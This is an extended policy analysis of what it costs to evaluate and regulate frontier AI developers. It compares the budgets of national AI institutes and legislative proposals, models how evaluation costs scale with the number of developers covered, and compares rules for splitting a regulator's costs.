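That is a rough average cost. AISI's earlier budgets may have been different, and "more than 30" could mean 31 or 39. The budget also covers work other than testing particular models before release, including more than £15 million in grants and a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Some costs are missing, because developers provide access to their models and other public programmes provide some of the computing. The average also counts a brief check the same as a long investigation. Above all, it does not show what reviewing one more model would cost. If half of the £132 million went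 on research and building tests, the average for the reviews themselves would be £2.2 million.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's total funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, so any estimate of its budget per model tested would be a guess.

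Such a division would mean little for the EU AI Office even with complete figures, because the office mainly supervises evaluations that developers run themselves and buys some expertise from outside bodies such as METR. Much of its budget therefore pays for regulation, and much of the cost of testing appears in other organisations' accounts.

New York's new evaluation centre at Binghamton has $55 million in funding. Spread over five years, that would be $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

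American proposals for a national evaluator differ by a factor of more than seven in yearly cost.

| Budget or proposal | Yearly amount | Separate setup cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | None |
| H.R. 9363, a bill to establish CAISI in law | $20 million | None |
| IFP's limited version of CAISI | $26 million | None |
| President's request for CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | None |
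| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2027 to 2029 | $100 million, plus fees | None |
| Federation of American Scientists' larger centre | $67 million to $155 million | $155 million to $275 million |

IFP's larger budget shows roughly how much an evaluator would spend on setup. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, while running tests and monitoring the industry would cost $13.7 million. Another $13.7 million would go to bringing experts into government and sharing findings. The remaining $32 million or so would cover support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. Computing makes up only about $6 million of that, based on IFP's percentages, so the total could rise considerably if AISI is right about the price of informative tests.

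The June 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would fund CAISI through both taxes and fees. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, which Congress would still have to appropriate. CAISI could also collect fees from licensed private auditors and from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as long as the fees did not exceed its costs. The fees would go into a separate account that CAISI could spend from without another vote in Congress.

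The same section of the draft expires three years after enactment, which is a short time for an organisation that has to build secure facilities. A hypothetical $150 million facility costs $50 million a year if spread over three years, compared with $15 million a year over ten. Representative Jay Obernolte, the draft's lead author, also proposed an amendment to H.R. 9363 for $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need.

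### Objections and replies

Hiring may be harder than building. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year for roles below senior leadership, and many of the staff in those roles turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP based its estimate on an average salary of about $195,000, which comes to about $350,000 with other employment costs.

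Supporters reply that AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff anyway. Some see the job as a temporary post, after which they can go back to industry. The draft Great American AI Act would help by letting CAISI pay specialists up to the vice president's salary. Short stays make expertise a recurring expense, though, because an evaluator with 100 specialists who each stay two years has to replace 50 every year. Staff who expect to return to the laboratories may also hesitate to offend them, much like a private auditor that wants another contract.

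Public funding also exposes an evaluator to budget cuts and political pressure. CAISI's appropriation stayed flat for three years while the models it tests became far more capable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, according to Transformer. In June, officials told it to stop issuing public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny division without a permanent leader. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

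A statute, a multi-year budget or a protected fee account would each make an evaluator more independent, but none would fully protect it from a determined president. On June 12, 2026, ten days after an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress considers these controls part of a de facto licensing regime. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose them. Private auditors would also be exposed to political pressure, because under H.R. 9925 a government official would license them and could revoke their licences.

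Relying on one evaluator also creates a single point of failure. Suppose an evaluator has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability. Adding a second one with the same error rate and unrelated methods would reduce the chance that both miss it to 1 percent. That may be worth the invented setup cost of $3 million a year, even though the spending would be waste under the natural monopoly calculation. The benefit shrinks if both evaluators use the same tests, since they will tend to make the same mistakes.

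Two national institutes can provide this second check. Transformer reports that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI's larger budget may explain this as much as its different methods, but either way the companies learned of weaknesses that CAISI had not reported. The arrangement depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. A month later, a minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

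An evaluator can also fail because it has too few staff. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would then depend on CAISI's capacity to meet its deadlines, so a budget cut could weaken it without any change in the law.

Critics also worry that one public body would settle on one method and work slowly. Sexton notes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months. AISI, by contrast, published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and its grants support researchers who may try other methods. But AISI only gives advice. An agency that can block a release would need evidence that could withstand a legal challenge, which would probably take longer to gather.

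One objection is that taxpayers would unfairly bear a cost that wealthy developers create. A government can address much of this objection by charging developers fees, and it can decide how to divide those fees separately from who runs the tests. Developers can also contribute in kind. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits and access for a British biosecurity initiative. However, such contributions may make a public body dependent on the companies it examines.

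Taxpayers also have a reason to pay part of the bill, because CAISI evaluates foreign models and advises other agencies, and American developers do not cause most of that work. Public funding keeps fixed costs from weighing more heavily on small companies. A developer that pays nothing for a review has no disadvantage against a larger rival, apart from the time its own staff spend on it.

### Public tools for private auditors

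A government can pay for the reusable parts of evaluation without doing every review itself. The leading example is AISI's Inspect, a software framework that runs a set of tasks on a model, records the responses and scores them. AISI released it as open source, so auditors can use it for free and add their own tests. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and related tools such as InspectCyber and ControlArena.

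In the earlier example of private auditors, specialised tests made up $2 million of each auditor's $3 million in yearly fixed costs. If the government supplied the tests, an auditor would break even with one client instead of three. The table assumes eight developers.

| Arrangement | Paid by government | Paid by auditors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two auditors, each with its own tests | None | $14 million | $14 million |
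| Two auditors using public tests | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Four auditors using public tests | $2 million | $12 million | $14 million |

Society could have four auditors instead of two for the same $14 million. Developers would still pay for their own reviews, and the auditors could compete on how well they investigated a company's records and decisions. But they would compete less on test design, and all four would miss whatever the public tests missed unless they also paid for private tests.

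The United States is developing tools of this kind. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a plan for shared test facilities involving the national laboratories, federal agencies and private organisations. Users would generally have to reimburse the laboratories for the resources they used, but would not have to build their own.

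Open-source software such as Inspect is the easiest part to share, because knowing how it works does not help a developer cheat. Tests based on classified information are much harder to distribute, since each auditor would need cleared staff and a secure place to work. A government could run those tests itself and leave private auditors to examine a developer's safety framework, records and staff. The government would then pay for the setup that is most expensive to duplicate, while private auditors did the work that has to be repeated at every company.

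## Does the cost per developer fall as coverage grows?

In the formula F/n + v, wider coverage lowers only F/n, each developer's share of the setup cost. It therefore saves little if most of the work is specific to each company. It saves even less if the shared work soon becomes outdated, or if v, the cost of a developer's own review, rises as the law covers more companies.

### Reusable and specific work

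Most evaluation tasks include some work that an evaluator can reuse and some that it has to repeat. A human baseline measures how well people perform the same tasks as the model. An uplift trial measures how much better people do a job with AI than without it.

| Task | What an evaluator can reuse | What each new developer or model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test suite | Test questions, scoring rules and software | Computing power for every attempt |
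| Human baseline | People's scores and completion times | Nothing, until the tasks change |
| Uplift trial | Laboratory, procedures and the results of the group without AI | More participants, if each model needs its own result |
| Secure access | Procedures, cleared staff and some equipment | A connection to another company's systems |
| Reporting | Templates, definitions and file formats | The facts about that company |
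| Drawing out a model's full abilities | General techniques | Prompts, tools and settings that suit the model |
| Interviews and checks of internal records | Lists of questions | Nearly all the work |

Academic research gives some idea of what tests cost to run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Preparing a benchmark could take someone a week before their shared software cut this to hours. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in computing, or roughly $4,400 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a cost of about $46,000 for 242 runs on a later version of the leaderboard, where each run takes an agent through a whole benchmark.

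Agents often succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a single run is weak evidence. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face platform, estimates that eight repetitions would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. The per-model cost is only 6 to 12 percent of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. Staff time probably accounts for most of the rest of the audit's cost.

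Costs also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent scored 40 percent at a cost of $1,577, while another with a different model and scaffold scored 42 percent for $171. A poor scaffold can hide what a model can do, so an auditor looking for dangerous capabilities may have to try several. The best scaffold for one developer's model may not suit another's, so this work belongs mostly in v.

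Researchers have found ways to make testing cheaper. For benchmarks made up of simple questions, testing on a small sample can preserve the ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. For agents, the reduction is only two to three and a half times. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, so the evaluator can stop early. Without early stopping, one pass through a software benchmark can cost more than $2,200. These methods mainly preserve scores and rankings. An auditor may care more about whether a model can ever complete the most dangerous task, which a smaller sample could leave out.

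Human baselines are cheap when ordinary people can do the tasks quickly. *ScrapeBench* (2026) reports a total of $2,160 for 180 people, who each earned $9 for 20 to 40 minutes of work. *CentaurEval* (2025) lists about $1,800 in payments to 45 experts in a programming study, plus $480 for software accounts. Harder subjects require people who are harder to find. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, the researchers recruited 24 specialists and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. An evaluator can compare any number of models with the same human results, so all of this spending belongs in F in the formula.

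Uplift trials cost far more. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do basic laboratory work with or without AI. AI seemed to help with some steps but did not significantly increase the number of people who completed all the core tasks. METR (2026), whose researcher helped run the trial, estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million. It also estimates that a leading virology test cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology test, cost $2.9 million.

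METR says most of the trial's costs were fixed, and that adding another model would be straightforward once the participants had been recruited. It suggests running such trials about twice a year and paying for them from a pool of company contributions or through government institutes. If two trials a year at $1.9 million each covered ten developers, each developer's share would be $380,000 a year.

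The saving is smaller if a regulator wants a separate result for each model. A study that lets participants choose among five models measures the effect of having all five, but a regulator deciding whether one developer needs stronger safeguards has to know what that developer's model contributed. Each model would then need its own group of participants, although every group could be compared with the same control group working without AI.

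In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that some already use standard task libraries and track versions of their testing software. Both practices let researchers share the cost of work they would otherwise repeat.

### Tests that wear out

A test loses much of its value when the best models solve nearly all of it, because it can no longer show how capable they are or rule out a danger. If n developers equally share the cost S of a setup that lasts L years, each pays S/(L × n) a year. A hypothetical $60 million setup that lasts three years costs $20 million a year, or $2 million for each of ten developers. If it lasts only one year, each pays $6 million.

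| Life of the setup | Yearly cost | Share with 5 developers | Share with 10 | Share with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $20 million | $4 million | $2 million | about $0.7 million |
| 2 years | $30 million | $6 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| 1 year | $60 million | $12 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| 6 months | $120 million | $24 million | $12 million | $4 million |

If a setup lasts a third as long, coverage has to triple to keep each developer's annual share of the cost the same, and few legislators could plan on that much growth. For example, if a law's coverage grew from 10 developers to 30 but its tests lasted one year instead of three, no developer would save anything on setup.

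Some important tests have become too easy for AI models. AI companies used to cite biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts as evidence that the models posed little risk. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR says models now beat experts on most such benchmarks, so these tests can no longer rule out a risk by themselves. That was one reason for the much more expensive laboratory trial. METR also notes that models tend to beat new benchmarks within months. Replacing a $2.9 million benchmark every six months would cost $5.8 million a year.

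METR's own software tests are a second example. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made its estimates for the strongest models more precise. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks, and the latest model it listed had already reached 16 hours.

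Replacement tests also tend to cost more than the ones they replace. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. If it paid three experts $150 an hour (an invented rate) to each attempt all 31, the bill would be about $112,000 if each attempt took eight hours and $558,000 if each took 40 hours.

Some parts of the setup last longer than others. If $20 million of the $60 million setup cost pays for secure rooms and software that last five years, and $40 million pays for tests that last one year, the yearly cost is $44 million. Ten developers would then pay $4.4 million each, compared with $6 million if everything had to be replaced every year.

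Wider coverage can also extend the useful life of a test. A benchmark that is too easy for the leading developers' models may still be hard for the model of a company two years behind them. If that model fails the old test, the evaluator may be able to skip newer, more expensive ones. Developers that enter the regime later could therefore be cheaper to review than the first, at least while they stay behind the frontier.

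### When reviews become more expensive

A shortage of experts also pushes v up as coverage grows. Few people can judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a biological weapon, and if 20 developers need them instead of 5, their pay will rise. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. The first large trial took four people more than a year.

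To put this into the formula, suppose each additional developer raises the cost of every review by c. The average cost becomes:

average cost = F/n + v + cn

If F stays at $20 million and v at $2 million, and c is $50,000, the average cost per developer falls until there are 20 developers and then rises.

| Covered developers | Share of setup | Cost of own review | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
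| 5 | $4 million | $2.25 million | $6.25 million |
| 10 | $2 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 20 | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| 40 | $0.5 million | $4 million | $4.5 million |
| 80 | $0.25 million | $6 million | $6.25 million |

The average cost per developer is lowest when n = √(F/c). If specialists are harder to find and c is $200,000, the minimum is at only 10 developers. The increase need not be permanent, because higher pay attracts more people and universities can train them. But a regime that expands faster than the supply of specialists will pay more in the meantime.

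New entrants may also differ from the developers already covered. The first ten might all sell general-purpose models over the internet, while the eleventh makes a model that designs proteins or lets anyone download its models. If the evaluator needs another $5 million a year of tests for that developer, F rises from $20 million to $25 million. Each of the eleven then pays about $2.3 million, up from $2 million when there were ten. The share does not fall below $2 million until 13 developers split the $25 million.

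A review can become more expensive even if n stays the same. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens per task, and some needed up to 50 million. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones.

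Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 78 tasks, and tokens cost $5 per million (an invented price). If each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens, the evaluator would spend at most $9,750 per model. If the limit is 50 million, the maximum is $195,000. Actual spending would be lower because agents finish many tasks early, but the evaluator would have to spend most of that amount again to test the next developer's model.

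Cheaper tokens will offset some of this increase. But they also let a criminal run a model for longer, so an evaluator that wants to know what a criminal could achieve has to raise its own token limit. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If it succeeds, the research will be a shared cost that reduces v for everyone.

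### Models and developers

More models will pass the compute thresholds in the next few years, but that does not mean more developers will share the setup costs. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed several thresholds. They projected that the total computing power used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, then divided that share among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

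| End of year | Models above 10^25 operations (90% range) | Models above 10^26 operations (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to the years 2020 through 2023, the actual numbers fell within its 90 percent ranges. This test is fairly lenient, because the method was fitted to data from the same years and the ranges are wide. The forecast's central figures are probably too low, because it relies on a database of notable models.

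None of these figures is a value of n, because they are running totals of models. A model released in 2025 still counts in 2028 even if its developer has withdrawn it. The totals include models from developers worldwide, many of which neither American nor European law would cover. One company may account for several models a year, and a small company may train a large model without reaching the revenue threshold in California or New York. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, some of which may also have duties.

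The cost per developer can rise as coverage grows if the number of models increases but the number of developers doesn't. The central forecasts imply about 17 new models above 10^26 operations in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Suppose eight developers release all of them in both years. Using the earlier invented costs of $0.8 million a year for each developer and $0.4 million for each model, the average cost of review per developer rises from about $1.7 million to $2.5 million. Each developer's share of a $20 million setup cost stays at $2.5 million, so its total bill rises from about $4.2 million to $5 million. If 16 developers released the 34 models instead, the average bill would fall to about $2.9 million.

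Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train models at the largest scale, but their assumptions allow for very different numbers of developers. They assume that the largest training run of a year uses between 5 and 50 percent of the computing power used to train released models. At most two developers could train a model that size if it took 50 percent, six if it took about 16 percent, near the middle of the range, and 20 if it took 5 percent.

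They also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest model so far. Their central forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold through 2028. A regulator could plan its staff around such a steady workload, but the steady number of models also makes it less likely that more developers will come in to share the setup costs.

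### Can AI automate compliance?

AI makes reviews harder, but it could also do some of the work. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-author place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but both predict in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will be able to run safety tests, watch for incidents, prepare transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. If the rules stay the same, compliance should become cheaper.

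O'Keefe and his co-author propose that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting a model's weights without permission if the model cost more than $10 million in computing to train and makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify the covered models. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent, would have to be available to every covered firm for at most $10,000 per evaluation, and would have to produce a summary that a person could check.

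Unlike a coverage threshold, an automatability trigger would limit what a rule costs any company, so it would answer much of the objection that fixed costs favour large developers. It would also give software companies reason to expect a market for compliance tools. O'Keefe and his co-author acknowledge the risk that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools do, in which case the law would start too late.

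The 1 percent limit may be hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, a tester would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch them all. The central forecast is that there will be only 81 models above 10^26 operations at the end of 2028, and most of them may not be dangerous. Testers could create more examples by modifying existing models, but these would resemble one another, and confirming that each one helped a novice could require a laboratory trial. The Secretary would probably have to accept weaker evidence or wait a long time.

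Some work will also be hard to automate. O'Keefe and his co-author mention guarding a data centre, running tests that require human testers, and waiting a mandatory fixed period before release. Staff interviews are probably another example, since auditors conduct them partly to learn what the computer records leave out.

Automation may strengthen the case for wide coverage. Suppose an evaluator builds a tool that raises F from $20 million to $26 million a year and cuts v from $2 million to $1 million. With five developers, the tool raises the average cost slightly, from $6 million to $6.2 million. With six, the average doesn't change, and with 30, it falls from about $2.7 million to $1.9 million. The tool might therefore not be worth building for a small regime.

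The savings could also disappear if regulators want stronger evidence as models become more dangerous. Suppose a review costs $1.6 million in staff and $50,000 in computing. Automation halves the staff cost, but the evaluator raises its computing budget twentyfold, as AISI did when it moved from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The total rises from $1.65 million to $1.8 million. The developer pays more but gets a much more thorough review, which would have cost $2.6 million without automation.

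### Paying for setup in several jurisdictions

A developer that operates in several jurisdictions may have to help pay for a separate office, test requirements and forms in each. Its share is then the sum of F/n across those jurisdictions. Adding a jurisdiction adds another F, even if the new one covers exactly the same companies.

Deadlines for reporting incidents already differ by jurisdiction. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

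Different definitions of an incident cause more duplication than different deadlines. A developer can meet every deadline by building one response team fast enough for the strictest rule and using it everywhere. With different definitions, lawyers have to decide whether the same event counts as an incident in each place, then complete separate forms and answer separate questions. If one regulator asks for a correction, they may have to correct the other reports too.

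Audit duties overlap less so far because Illinois will require outside audits but California and New York do not. Signatories to the EU's code are expected to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, but the developer remains responsible for the evaluation. Duplication would grow if other states also required outside audits but wrote their own standards.

Governments could pool these costs in several ways. The table uses invented figures for ten developers that all operate in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. It assumes that each jurisdiction has an office that costs $5 million a year, which the developers fund, and that each developer needs a separate $1 million audit and $200,000 of paperwork for each jurisdiction. With a common filing, the paperwork for each additional jurisdiction costs $50,000 instead of $200,000. Under mutual recognition, regulators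 accept each other's audits, and a developer pays $100,000 for each local supplement. The federal law replaces the three state offices with one that costs $8 million.

| Arrangement | Share of offices | Paperwork | Audits | Total per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate regimes | $2 million | $0.8 million | $4 million | $6.8 million |
| Common filing | $2 million | $0.35 million | $4 million | $6.35 million |
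| Mutual recognition of audits | $2 million | $0.8 million | $1.3 million | $4.1 million |
| Federal law replaces the three states | $1.3 million | $0.4 million | $2 million | $3.7 million |
| Federal law, and the EU accepts the same audit | $1.3 million | $0.4 million | $1.1 million | $2.8 million |

A common filing saves the least here but is probably the easiest to arrange, because each regulator can keep its own standards. It could include test results as well as incident reports. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run the same test and publish only a final score that nobody else can build on. The article recommends a shared format for detailed results. An auditor would still have to check results the developer supplies, but it could repeat only a sample and spend the rest of its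 budget on new tests.

Mutual recognition saves much more if audits are expensive. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can already use the results of a single audit of a medical-device maker's quality controls. California has taken two small steps in this direction. SB 813 tells the state to accept some existing audits where practicable, and SB 53 lets it recognise a federal standard for incident reports. But mutual recognition requires regulators to trust one another's auditors. If they insist that the common audit meet every jurisdiction's strictest requirement, it may cost well over $1 million, and a developer active in only one state would pay for checks its own regulator did not request.

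Federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws, removes the duplicate offices as well as the duplicate audits. In this example, it would save money compared with separate state regimes if the new federal office cost less than $39 million a year. The main federal proposals range from well below that amount to well above it, though a larger office would presumably also do more testing. Preemption would not affect European rules. If Congress overrides only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, as Representative Trahan's reworked bill reportedly would, developers could still face both a federal regime and a stricter state one.

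### Economies of scale in other regulators

The best measurements come from professional licensing. In *Cost-efficiency review of the health professional regulators* (2012), Ball, Redding and colleagues, economists in Oxford, compared the nine bodies that regulate healthcare workers in the UK. These ranged from a pharmacy regulator in Northern Ireland with about 2,100 members to the nursing regulator with about 662,000. The economists took each body's spending for 2010 or 2010/11, removed one-off costs and activities that the others didn't share, and divided the rest by the number of registered professionals.

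On average, a body with twice as many professionals spent 19 percent less on each. The difference varied with the type of work.

| Type of work | Difference in cost per professional when the number doubles |
|---|---|
| Governance | −27% |
| Checking education and training | −27% |
| Setting standards | −26% |
| Registration | −17% |
| Handling complaints about individuals | −10% |
| All work | −19% |

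The savings are much larger for setting standards than for handling complaints, each of which needs its own investigation. This fits the division between F and v. Regulators achieved most of the savings by the time they covered 100,000 to 200,000 professionals, roughly the minimum efficient scale. Ball and colleagues estimated that merging two small regulators would save £0.6 million a year, before merger costs, out of a total system cost of about £200 million.

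Nine regulators are a small sample, and size explained only 57 percent of the variation in their costs (on a logarithmic scale). The regulator for doctors and the one for professions such as physiotherapy were similar in size, with 239,000 and 215,000 members, but the first spent £368 per member and the second £76. Most of the gap came from complaints, which cost the doctors' regulator £244 per member and the other £45. In this comparison, the difficulty of the work mattered far more than the number of people sharing the overhead.

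Australia regulates its health professions through one national scheme, yet its cost per professional was slightly higher than Britain's, where nine separate bodies did the work. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the British regulators, put the Australian scheme's cost at A$214 million a year, or A$346 per professional, which implies about 619,000 professionals. A single scheme still needs expertise in every profession it covers, so merging regulators may remove some duplicate offices without removing much specialist work.

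A regulator of AI developers would work at a very different scale. In the basic illustration, going from 5 developers to 10 cuts the average cost by a third, and going from 10 to 20 cuts it by a quarter. Doubling from about 16 developers cuts it by 19 percent, the same as the British figure. Only the percentages are comparable, because every health regulator in the study had at least 2,000 members and reviewing an AI developer takes far longer than registering a nurse. If reviewing a developer is more like investigating a complaint than keeping a register, the 10 percent figure may be the better guide, and doubling the number of developers covered would save each of them relatively little.

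## How the shared costs can be divided among developers

Under the formula F/n, every developer pays an equal share of the setup cost, but a regulator can divide the bill in other ways. The method it chooses may affect a small developer's share more than the number of companies covered does. In the example below, dividing the bill by revenue instead of equally cuts the smallest developer's share from $4 million to about $108,000. Equal shares would be that small only if at least 111 developers split the same bill.

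### Four ways to split one bill

A hypothetical office costs $12 million a year and oversees three developers, with revenue of $50 billion, $5 billion and $500 million. Each developer pays $4 million if they split the cost equally, or about 0.02 percent of its revenue if they split it in proportion to revenue.

The office could also divide the bill in proportion to each developer's training compute. If the largest developer used 60 percent of the group's total for that compute, the middle one 30 percent and the smallest 10 percent, they would pay $7.2 million, $3.6 million and $1.2 million.

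A flat charge can cover general costs, with a separate charge for the time staff spend on each company. Suppose three developers split $6 million in general costs equally. The office also bills $300 an hour for staff time, and its staff spend 10,000 hours on the largest developer, 6,000 on the middle one and 4,000 on the smallest.

The Shapley rule suits facilities that developers need in different amounts. It divides capacity into layers, and the developers that need a layer split its cost equally. Suppose an office for the smallest developer alone would cost $3 million, one for the middle developer $6 million and one for the largest $12 million, and that the $12 million office could serve all three. All three need the first $3 million of capacity, so each pays $1 million towards it. The middle and largest developers split the next $3 million, and the largest pays the remaining $6 million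 alone.

| Rule | Developer with $50 billion | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4 million (0.008% of revenue) | $4 million (0.08%) | $4 million (0.8%) |
| Shares by revenue | $10.8 million (0.02%) | $1.1 million (0.02%) | $0.1 million (0.02%) |
| Flat charge plus hourly charge | $5 million (0.01%) | $3.8 million (0.08%) | $3.2 million (0.64%) |
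| Shapley rule | $8.5 million (0.017%) | $2.5 million (0.05%) | $1 million (0.2%) |

Shapley's general definition, from 1953, gives the same result but takes more calculation. The developers are treated as joining one at a time, and each pays whatever its arrival adds to the cost of the office. These amounts depend on the order, so each developer's share is its average payment over all six possible orders. The smallest developer adds $3 million in the two orders in which it comes first. It adds nothing in the other four, because a larger developer has already paid for enough capacity, so its share is $1 million. The middle developer adds $6 million in two orders, $3 million in one and nothing in three, so its share is $2.5 million.

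Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen showed in 1973 that paying by layers always gives this average when users differ only in how much of a facility they need. The standard example is an airport runway, which has to be long enough for the largest aircraft. Small aircraft help pay only for the length they need.

### Which developers subsidise others

Economists often test a division of costs by asking whether any company or group of companies pays more than it would cost to run an office overseeing it alone. Equal shares fail this test because the smallest developer pays $4 million, while an office overseeing it alone would cost $3 million. The two smaller developers together pay $8 million, while an office overseeing just the two of them would cost $6 million, so they subsidise the largest developer, which has nine times their combined revenue.

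The flat charge plus hourly charge also fails, though by less, because the two smaller developers pay $7 million together. Shares by revenue pass because the largest developer, despite paying 90 percent of the bill, pays $10.8 million, less than the $12 million it would pay alone. The Shapley rule also passes. The largest developer could pay anything from $6 million to $12 million without a subsidy in either direction, so the test cannot be used to choose between these two rules. That choice depends on whether one thinks companies should pay according to their means, which favors shares by revenue, or for what they use, which favors the Shapley rule.

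The Shapley rule saves small developers less when most of the cost, such as the cost of writing rules, is common to everyone. If an office for the smallest developer alone would cost $9 million and one for the middle developer $10 million, the largest developer pays $5.5 million, the middle one $3.5 million and the smallest $3 million. If each developer alone would need the full $12 million office, the rule gives equal shares.

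Those capacity figures are also hard to establish, because nobody has built the offices they describe. The rule is more practical for a facility with known users. For example, if only two of three developers have models that need testing in a secure biology laboratory, those two can split its cost and the third can pay nothing.

### Entry, incentives and avoidance

A levy is most likely to discourage a company that has just crossed the coverage threshold. Suppose a fourth developer, also with $500 million in revenue, joins the first three and the office still costs $12 million. The fourth developer would pay $3 million under equal shares, $750,000 under the Shapley rule and about $107,000 under shares by revenue.

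The division rule also affects how much existing developers gain from a lower threshold. Adding the newcomer saves each of them $1 million a year if costs are split equally, but saves the largest less than $100,000 if they are split by revenue. A large developer that wanted to burden smaller rivals would therefore gain more from lobbying for a lower threshold if the levy were equal.

A good levy would also discourage developers from causing unnecessary work. Suppose one developer's careless record-keeping adds 1,000 hours to the office's work, at a cost of $300,000. Under equal shares, that developer pays $100,000 and the other two pay the rest. Under shares by revenue, the largest developer would pay about $270,000 if it were at fault, but the smallest would pay less than $3,000. Only the hourly charge makes the developer at fault pay the full amount.

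Hourly charges can discourage developers from reporting incidents or asking how a rule applies, because they may be billed for the time staff spend replying. A developer could save money by reporting less or waiting until it is certain that the law requires a report. A regulator could reduce this problem by using the common fund to pay for handling questions and incident reports, and billing individual developers only for long investigations. Someone outside the regulator also needs to check the hours, because the regulator both records them and collects the money.

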